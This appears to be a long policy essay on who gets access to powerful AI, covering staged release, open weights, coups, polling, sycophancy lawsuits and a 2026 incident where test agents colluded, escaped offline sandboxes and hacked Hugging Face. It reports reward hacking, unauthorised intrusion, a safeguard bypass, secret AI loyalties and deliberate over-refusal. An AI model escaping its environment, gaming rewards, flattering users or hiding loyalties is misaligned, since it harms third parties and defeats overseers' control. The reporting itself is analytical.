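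People can also benefit from Mythos without having access to it. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than letting customers give the model instructions.

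All this complicates the promise that everyone will get access later. The public already has most of what the model can do, but there is no date for the rest, and Howard would say that the have-nots are still waiting. For hacking and dangerous biology, the last stage may be a permanent system of permits, or it may come when another developer publishes a similar model without safeguards.

### Staged access for open weights

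A developer of open-weight models can't offer a safe version of a model alongside a less restricted one, because anyone who downloaded the safe version could remove its safeguards. The developer can instead delay publication, as Z.AI did for GLM-5.3, or move through the tiers of openness that *Beyond the Binary* proposes. It can also remove dangerous material from the data before training.

In October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement, and the published model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. This shouldn't be very surprising, given how much knowledge attack and defence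 share.

Removal looks more promising for biology, where an attacker depends more on specific facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, while safeguards added after training failed at least ten times sooner. Filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks.

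This is much better than safeguards that someone can remove for $200, but it would not demand much of a determined attacker. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so the attack takes about 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or 10¹⁹, calculations. A single data-centre chip can do that in less than a day. Collecting the text may be harder, and a much larger model would cost more to retrain, but as with removing safeguards, only one skilled team has to succeed.

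Another weakness of the filtered models was that they could readily use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. Someone who connects such a model to a search engine may therefore recover some of what the developer removed, if that information is public. Removal probably does most to slow people who wouldn't know what to search for. That may be enough to lengthen the buffer, even if it can't make a model permanently safe.

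### Who chooses, and who has to wait

Someone has to decide who gets access first in a staged release, and so far this has mostly been the company that sells the model. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Early access is worth money, and the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's launch partners while some of their competitors had to wait. The companies that grant access also benefit, because they can charge for a dangerous model while keeping it away from the public.

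Anthropic has now published its access criteria, which makes favouritism harder. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. For now, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a user's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI's identity checks leave less room for favouritism, at least below the top tier. If the only alternative is to give attackers the model on the same day, some unfairness among defenders seems acceptable for a few months, but it is much harder to justify permanently.

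Small defenders have a related complaint. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford it, while the open-source projects they depend on have no such budgets. To make up for this, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security in August, and OpenAI has offered free scanning that has reached over 1,000 projects. A small hospital also doesn't need the model if the company that writes its software has it, but it does need to install patches quickly, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Credits don't help much with installing patches or with the shortage of volunteers to write them.

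Rival developers may release a similar model before defenders are ready. Supporters of staged access expect this, and OpenAI gave the coming spread of such models, including open-weight ones, as a reason for starting its programme. A temporary head start can still help defenders, but how much it helps depends on how quickly they work compared with how quickly rivals catch up.

On the open-source side of Glasswing, patching is not nearly fast enough. In November, maintainers had about 4,460 reported flaws still to patch. At the autumn's rate of roughly 100 patches a month, clearing them would take more than three and a half years, even with no new reports. Some of these reports are wrong or trivial, and more money and better tools could speed up the work. Still, Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within a year, so maintainers will have to choose which flaws to leave open, and inflated severity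 ratings make it harder to choose well.

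## Whether access to AI gives people power over it

A volunteer who passes Anthropic's checks can use Mythos to repair software, but can't decide what the model refuses to do, how long the access lasts or who else gets it. The democratisation argument depends on the idea that spreading AI also spreads power, which may be true of only some kinds of access.

People use a model when they get answers from it. They control it if they can decide how it behaves and whether it keeps running. They have a say in the rules if they can influence what developers may build and release, for example by voting. A tenant uses a flat, the landlord controls it, and both can vote for the council that writes the housing rules. Someone who never uses AI can still vote for a safety law. A programmer who has downloaded an open-weight model controls her own copy but has no influence over what its developer trains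 next.

People can use an AI model and still have little control over it, as Fable 5 shows. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic at first told users whenever a weaker model answered their requests, unless the requests looked like attempts to train another model on Fable's answers. This dismayed AI researchers, who could no longer be sure which model was answering them.

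### How a few people could rule without everyone else

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need, even in an established democracy, and describe three ways it might happen.

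- A head of state or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally.
- The head of an AI project builds a secret loyalty into its systems. The systems pass their security tests, the army adopts them, and they later help to carry out a coup.
- A few people keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading or hacking. They use it to gain power until they can take over the state.

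This is a forecast that assumes AI will be able to do most of the work of an army or a civil service, and nobody has yet staged such a coup. But restricting access could be dangerous in a way that ordinary monopolies are not, because whoever controlled the AI might need few people to cooperate, while even a company that controls all the oil needs workers to pump it.

Wider access helps most against the danger of exclusive access. If the legislature, the courts and rival companies have AI about as good as that of people plotting a coup, they have some chance of discovering the plot and defending their own networks. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their strongest systems with several independent groups. Vetted access could be enough, without giving the systems to everybody. The users would have to be different from Glasswing's members, whom Anthropic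 chose because they look after important software. A programme meant to prevent coups would include institutions that can stand up to a government.

Access does much less to protect people from an army of loyal machines, because that danger depends on whose orders the machines obey, which a citizen with a chatbot can't change. Ordinary users are also unlikely to discover a secret loyalty by asking questions. An auditor would need the weights and the training records, and might still miss it. Davidson and colleagues propose addressing these dangers through audits, rules on how governments may use AI, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers.

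The same worry has an economic version. The blogger Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, points out that most people now do work that others depend on, and can stop doing it if somebody threatens their political rights. If AI does the work, powerful people have less reason to care what voters want. Giving every worker an AI assistant would not restore this bargaining power if employers could run the same assistant without the worker.

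Wide access might even help people who want to seize power. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as strong hacking abilities spread, fewer people will be needed to disrupt a state. A small group could attack important digital systems when the government is already weak. It seems plausible that this would cause chaos, but governing afterwards is much harder, and a group with the same AI as everyone else would still need a lot of human help to do it. So wide access may make coups easier to attempt but successful ones harder to sustain, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

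### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Citizens can use AI as a check on their government only if the government cannot switch the AI off. In June 2026 the US government more or less switched off the strongest model on sale to the public.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to it and to its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

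The order did not mention Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it repeated the work with other models. Weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the order protected nobody from this particular danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, though it named the models it had tested.

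Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. This ended a standoff that had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) wrote that the dispute left the company and the administration in a "fragile truce".

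Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models, along with staff and computing power. So the government gained more influence over future releases, and Anthropic got its product back. Users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions by Anthropic's count, had no part in either decision. They had substitutes because the order covered only two models from one company. This is some evidence for Naam's view that competition protects people, though competition would not have protected them from an order covering the whole industry.

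Somebody who worries mainly about misuse could see this more favourably, because the government stopped a model within hours, as we would want if the bypass had been serious. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process and a basis in technical facts. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that nobody had settled who should make such a decision, what evidence should trigger it, or how the public would know it was justified. It also quotes Toner's suggestion to assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. This would include models that only the company's own staff can use, which matter most for Davidson and colleagues' fear of exclusive access.

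The next such order could be more selective. Anthropic now asks some security workers for a passport before giving them access to Mythos. These checks let the company widen access safely, but they could also make it easier to cut off only the users of one nationality.

### Weights without computers

Dean Ball had worried about something like the June order a few months earlier, before he joined OpenAI. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he said foreign governments already feared that an American president might get angry with a country such as Brazil and turn off the public services that ran on American models. A government can't recall model weights that thousands of people already have, and Ball described open weights as an "insurance policy" in a long fight between citizens who depend on AI and governments that want to control it.

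Nathan Lambert replied that even a very strong open model with two trillion weights would be of little use without the right equipment and expertise. He roughly guessed that running it would take 80 servers full of Nvidia chips and cost $100,000 a day. That is about $36 million a year, which a bank or a government ministry could pay but almost no individual could. Most people would have to use an open model through a company that hosts it, and that company could cut them off as Anthropic did, though they could at least choose among several hosts, perhaps in different countries. A city or a large cooperative could also run its own model, which would cost each person a dollar a day if 100,000 people could share Lambert's 80 servers.

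Equal access to a model also doesn't give people equal power. If a citizen can afford to run one copy and a government can run a million, the government can read every message its citizens send, while the citizen can get help with tasks such as writing a letter of complaint. In this kind of contest, computing power matters more than access to the weights.

Falling costs should help citizens somewhat. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. A model small enough to run on a laptop is hard for any company or government to take away. But governments and large companies benefit from falling costs too, so the models citizens can run on a laptop might always be well behind theirs.

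The people who run a model may also have little influence over the values it was trained to follow. In remarks published by the AI Now Institute (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, says that a country with powerful servers that takes its models and rules from Silicon Valley or Beijing has "just distributed the terminals" of a central authority. It might even be worse off, because the local servers give that authority a way to collect data in real time. Open weights address part of this criticism, since a country can run the model without sending data abroad and fine-tune it to suit local needs, but it will still start from choices that somebody else made.

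### Dickens's plan for personal AI

Even if people can't match the strongest developer individually, perhaps they can together. Dickens sketches a plan based on this idea, in which everyone has a personal AI to protect their interests. He considers the obvious version hopeless, because somebody would have to build superintelligence first and then give it away. His alternative has three steps.

1. Give everyone an AI assistant that is smart but not superintelligent.
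2. Improve the technology slightly, so that the new model could not defeat all the old ones combined.
3. Give everyone the new model, and repeat.

The second step makes the third credible. If the improvement is small enough, a developer that kept the new model and used it to try to take control would start a fight with the rest of the world and lose, so it does better to share the model.

Dickens doesn't say how small the improvement has to be, but a simple calculation gives some idea. Suppose one developer runs a share *c* of the world's AI computing power, and its new model does *k* times as much work per computer as everyone else's. The developer's strength is then *k* × *c*, and everyone else's is 1 − *c*. The balance holds only if *k* is less than (1 − *c*)/*c*, so progress has to be slower when computing power is more concentrated. A developer with 10% of the computing power could have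 a model up to nine times as effective as the others without upsetting the balance. With 25%, the limit is three times. With 50%, any improvement would upset the balance.

This is optimistic, because it assumes that everyone else would notice the danger and act together. They might not even know that the new model existed, since companies use models internally before releasing them. The plan also seems to fail with hosted access, because a developer that runs everybody's assistants on its own machines can switch them off before the fight begins. People would need open weights, or at least assistants from companies that the developer doesn't control, and enough computing power to run them.

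Dickens gives the plan a 1–10% chance of avoiding the problem of a developer that won't share. He doubts it would help at all if attacking is easier than defending, because a few people could then use their personal AI to do catastrophic damage. The plan would also protect only those who can use an assistant, which he notes excludes factory-farmed chickens.

The plan also requires AI to improve slowly, and companies in a race won't slow down on their own. Dickens thinks slowing them would take a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips, a ban on AI that improves itself, and some way to shut down the data centres of anyone who breaks the rules. A treaty to pause development would need much the same measures, so he prefers a pause. He calls democratising AI "less bad than a lot of other plans", if people implement it very carefully.

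If Dickens is right, keeping power decentralised would itself require strong central enforcement, at least during rapid AI progress. Altman's choice between unilateral control and decentralised power omits this. Employees of the leading companies warned in July that AI research may soon be automated. The small steps in Dickens's plan would be hardest to guarantee at that point.

### Two letters and one set of owners

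In the letter on open weights published that month, Microsoft and others say they want to give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on" (text hosted by Microsoft, 2026). That would be more than access, but they don't ask for any change in who owns the data centres or the companies that train the models.

Scott (2026) criticises both July letters in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. He argues that open weights would embed AI more deeply in the economy and public life, while the scheme in "Pacing the Frontier" could make a few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. He expects the two together to produce a two-tier arrangement.

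The criticism seems fair when applied to the open-weights letter, whose signatories include many of the companies that sell chips and computing power. It is more speculative when applied to "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories did not ask for their employers to be in charge. Still, governments would probably need those employers' expertise, and the June dispute ended with Anthropic helping to draft an industry standard for judging how serious a bypass is.

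Changing the owner would not necessarily solve the problem either. If the state took over the data centres, it would control both the army and the AI, and nonplus roughly estimates that most of the risk of extreme concentration of power comes from routes that involve a head of government. Dividing ownership among companies, public bodies and several countries looks safer than giving it all to one of them, though it makes slow, coordinated progress harder.

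Supporters of open weights can reply that partial access is better than none. Ball treats open models as insurance and doesn't claim that they prevent the harm they insure against. A journalist whose government leans on AI companies could use a mediocre open model to search leaked documents, and a hospital could keep working after an order like the one in June. The reply seems right when people mainly need information or skill, but it is much less convincing when they need to resist force, or when the same open model gives dangerous abilities to others. Ball and Lambert also agreed that it was unclear who would keep paying for open models.

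### What the public wants

People who can't control AI may still have a say in its rules, and pollsters have asked Americans many times what rules they want.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has hardly changed since.

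Large majorities also accept slower progress in return for safety. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 77% called AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

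People's answers depend a good deal on the alternative they are offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
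| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required government review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

Support for banning stronger AI systems until research proved them safe fell from 63% to 21% once people could choose safety standards instead. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. Given the fall in support for a ban, many of them might have accepted a weaker measure. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute both campaign or advise on AI safety, and the AI Policy Institute recruited its sample from people who had signed up for online surveys, so differences of a few points mean little. These problems can't explain a margin of 78 to 8, but the standards in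 the question covered biological weapons and loss of human control, and few people will say they want no rules about those.

Surveys with other sponsors had similar results. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents found the argument that regulation may harm innovation persuasive, but majorities in both parties supported all five proposals for regulating AI domestically. Caridi-Doyle, of the RAND Corporation, surveyed 2,000 adults and found very strong support for oversight of the most powerful systems.

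However, Americans seem to want the government and technology companies to restrain each other. In February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of its models, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for a technology think tank. Sixty-seven percent said private technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even when the government disagrees, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

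These results weaken the democratic case for unrestricted release. If, as Seger and colleagues argue, a release is democratic only when the people it affects would choose it through a fair process, then publishing a dangerous model without required testing is probably undemocratic in the United States. The polls are weaker evidence about wide access itself, because most of the questions were about safety rules, which are compatible with a billion people using a model that has passed its tests. The polls also left out nearly everyone outside the United States who could download the model.

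### Should a majority choose your tools?

Masley objects to letting majorities decide such things at all. He imagines a town where 80% of people are Catholic and 10% are Muslim. If the whole town votes on every building, the Muslims may never get a mosque, even on land they have bought. He calls this "homogenizing democracy", in which the majority imposes its idea of a good life on everyone. He prefers "pluralist democracy", in which people have control over how they are governed but can't force their neighbours to live as they do. On this view, a product that a quarter of people like and half hate should stay on the market. He notes that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day.

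In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results*, 54% of respondents would not allow publicly available AI tools to provide medical information, even without a diagnosis or treatment plan, while 27% would. For personalised legal advice, 49% were against and 27% in favour. A government that followed these preferences would take away some of the most useful things a chatbot does, and people who can't easily pay a doctor or a lawyer would lose the most.

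In a January 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans by FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, 72% were at least somewhat concerned that governments could use AI laws to criminalise criticism of officials.

Masley accepts some limits to his argument. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons, and the same right to stop AI from making very powerful weapons easy to get. He also thinks they may demand unusual measures against the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies. He draws the line roughly at tools that endanger other people, which clearly allows medical information but rules out help with a pathogen. A model that finds security flaws is harder to classify because both attackers and defenders can use it.

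Somebody still has to set the limits, and companies have not been good at letting outsiders help. Masley reprints an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, describes Google's attempt to set up an ethics board with nine independent members. Its members could not have blocked a technology and would have seen only what the company showed them. Campaigners objected to one conservative member, several people resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. Google's parent company then lost enthusiasm for a plan to make DeepMind legally responsible to everyone its decisions affected. A company can abandon a voluntary arrangement whenever it becomes awkward, so giving the public a lasting say probably requires legislation.

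## Whether society can learn from small accidents before large ones

Legislators usually find out which rules they need after something has gone wrong, and companies often learn the same way. Developers who practise iterative deployment do this deliberately, repairing the faults that users find in one model before releasing a stronger one. If this works, wide access to today's models causes a little harm now but produces knowledge that helps to make the next models safe and prevents much greater harm later.

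The argument that society can learn from small accidents before large ones depends on AI improving gradually. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any task a person can, to arrive in one sudden leap. Before such a leap, a developer can only practise by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so it can study how people use the current one to learn how to make the next one safe. People who expected a leap tended to see the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while people who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

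Use probably reveals faults that testing misses, because hundreds of millions of users try things that testers did not think of in a few weeks.

But society can learn from early harm only under certain conditions. Suppose a chatbot recommends too much of a common painkiller for children. The error has to make a few children mildly ill before it makes many of them very ill. A parent or doctor has to notice, and somebody has to trace the illness to the chatbot rather than to a misread label. The developer then has to correct the model people are using, which it can't do if they have downloaded the weights. The lesson also has to apply to the next model, and OpenAI admits that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

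### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version less than a tenth that size. It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam, or to impersonate others online. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

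Altman now thinks the worry about GPT-2 was obviously misplaced. But Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and has since left OpenAI, argues that the model deserved a lot of caution at the time, and that releasing it in stages was entirely consistent with OpenAI's current practice of iterative deployment.

Brundage seems to have the stronger argument. A precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears, and OpenAI could not have known in February what it knew by November. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warns against concluding that OpenAI looked silly "without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake". One likely reason that little went wrong is that GPT-2 wrote too badly to be much use to a fraudster. If so, we can learn very little from its release about the risks of releasing a model that writes well.

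Some of the misuse that people feared in 2019 came later, with better models. In a comment to the US government on open weights, OpenAI says that it caught attackers using GPT-4 to help with hacking, and that it could not have stopped them if the weights had been public. So open weights can make harm harder to notice as well as to correct.

GPT-2 is a poor test of whether society learns from small accidents, because it didn't cause one. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model doesn't seem to have done much harm, but it could not have lasted much longer, because two young researchers published their own model of the same size in August 2019, before OpenAI had released the original.

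### A chatbot that flattered its users

The GPT-4o episode is a much better example of iterative deployment working. OpenAI finished releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, started restoring the previous version on Monday, and finished about a day later.

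OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the probable cause of the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In one stage of training, a model writes many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. In this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the score. People often like answers that agree with them, so this seems to have weakened the part of the score that had limited flattery. Several other changes had looked good separately but may have made the problem worse in combination.

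OpenAI could have caught the model's sycophancy earlier. Some of its expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with a small group is awkward for supporters of iterative deployment because it was itself an early, limited release, and its results were misleading. Users liked the behaviour that was wrong with the model. A company that learns mainly from its users' approval will find faults that annoy users much sooner than faults that please them.

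Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o didn't end the harm. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* says that ChatGPT had already been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while, and that the update made this much worse. OpenAI noticed the sudden change within days, but the older problem had no clear starting date.

### Users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated the share of its users who show signs of serious distress (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*). The table lists these shares, and the last column applies them to the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI had reported that spring (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

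| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of users in a given week | Out of 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change a lot. The figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any group of 500 million people includes many who are in crisis, and some of them may have found the chatbot helpful. To learn from the harm, somebody would have to work out which people would have been better off without the chatbot, and nobody can do that from usage figures.

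OpenAI updated its model with help from more than 170 clinicians and estimated that the new version gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer bad answers, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI wrote the standards and did most of the measuring itself. Still, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its basic safety tests for future models, so the lesson should carry over to them.

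Lessons from accidents come too late for the people already harmed. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. In November lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had killed themselves. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese log of AI incidents that cites the Associated Press. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

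OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits. Florida became the first state to sue the company in June 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight state complaints and five private ones in a single week of October. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no system can be perfect and that the company already has protections for teenagers that many competitors lack.

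These are allegations, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. But a lawsuit is one of the few ways outsiders can trace harm to a cause, because a court can make a company hand over records it would not have published. Learning this way is slow. GPT-4o's flattery was at its worst for a few days, and the courts are still dealing with cases about the model a year and a half later.

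### Should everyone have fewer options to protect a few?

OpenAI responded to these cases partly by making ChatGPT more restrictive for everyone. In October 2025 Altman acknowledged that the restrictions had made it less useful and less enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems, and said the company would relax them for adults. Families who have lost someone can reply that a person in a crisis can't easily judge what is safe, so the usual argument for letting adults choose is weaker here.

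Restricting only the people at risk would be better, but they are hard to identify. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal intent, a detector that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how the chatbot responds. If it shows a helpline number to all of them, the mistakes do very little harm. If it ends the conversation, nearly 10,000 people lose help with a novel or a psychology essay, and some of the 1,350 lose the only thing they were willing to talk to. This makes a good case for mild measures that apply to everyone, and a much weaker one for severe measures that rely on a detector like this.

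Strict limits are easier to defend for children, and OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Such limits have a drawback for adults too, because a company must work out everyone's age to treat children differently.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's internal prototype was mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company was measuring how well several models could attack software and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability.

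Many of the 898 test problems may have been impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Some agents went looking for the answers. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and offline, but these ones found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, shared what they learned, and broke into Hugging Face because they thought the solutions might be there. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the system's designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents recognised that the intrusion was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part.

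The damage was limited. The intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, they also got into an application that one of Modal Labs' customers had left unsecured. Early reports had described this, not quite accurately, as a break-in at Modal itself. Some observers called the incident the first real case of loss of control, though people did regain control. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more damage.

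OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot", but its own account shows that there had been earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After the agents' activity causes an outage, security staff open an investigation and make repairs |
| 8 July | With the tests running again, agents get back online and resume their messages |
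| 9–13 July | The models attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its part public |

The problem appeared about six weeks before the attack, and somebody noticed it. But the people who handled the July outage didn't know about the messages or what they meant. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was monitoring the tests properly. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time.

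OpenAI also had a system to monitor the reasoning that models write down as they work, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. So OpenAI already had much of the knowledge it needed. Iterative deployment is supposed to supply such knowledge, but a company in a hurry may not use it.

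Finding the cause went better. OpenAI published a long technical report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour. OpenAI found that agents had cheated in increasingly elaborate ways during one training run, which had rewarded them for it. METR wants such independent investigations to become normal, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

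OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned run. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning in such tests. When staff get a very serious alert, they are supposed to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These are real corrections, but they didn't end the trouble. Another agent escaped in September, and OpenAI disclosed the disabled security alerts in October.

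Senators of both parties also quickly questioned OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). One of them, Josh Hawley, called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the incident as an example. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their strongest models if the government ordered it. However, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would only have to report events outside structured testing. The rule would therefore probably not have covered the accident the bill cites. This gap is understandable, because the text dates from before anyone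 outside OpenAI and Hugging Face knew about the attack. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), European law did require a report in this case but may not in future ones.

### What the incident means for access

Both sides of the access debate can cite this incident. Supporters of wide access can point out that keeping the model from the public did not prevent the accident. OpenAI had put its best protections around the models that customers used but left them off in the tests. When it later repeated the tests with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. The internal tests were more dangerous than customer use, and outsiders could not see them.

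Safety advocates can reply that this is a reason to regulate what happens inside companies rather than to give such a model to everyone. A public copy with similar safeguards removed could do the same thing on anybody's computer.

The response to the attack supports wide access more directly. The commercial models that refused much of Hugging Face's analysis were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The Stack quotes Anthropic admitting in June that it had set Fable's filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. The security team used the open-weight GLM 5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. Willison thinks this is the strongest evidence so far that unequal access to models makes software harder to protect.

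Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is more restrained. It says that the company's experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", although we might expect a company that makes its money from open models to blame the safeguards. It advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

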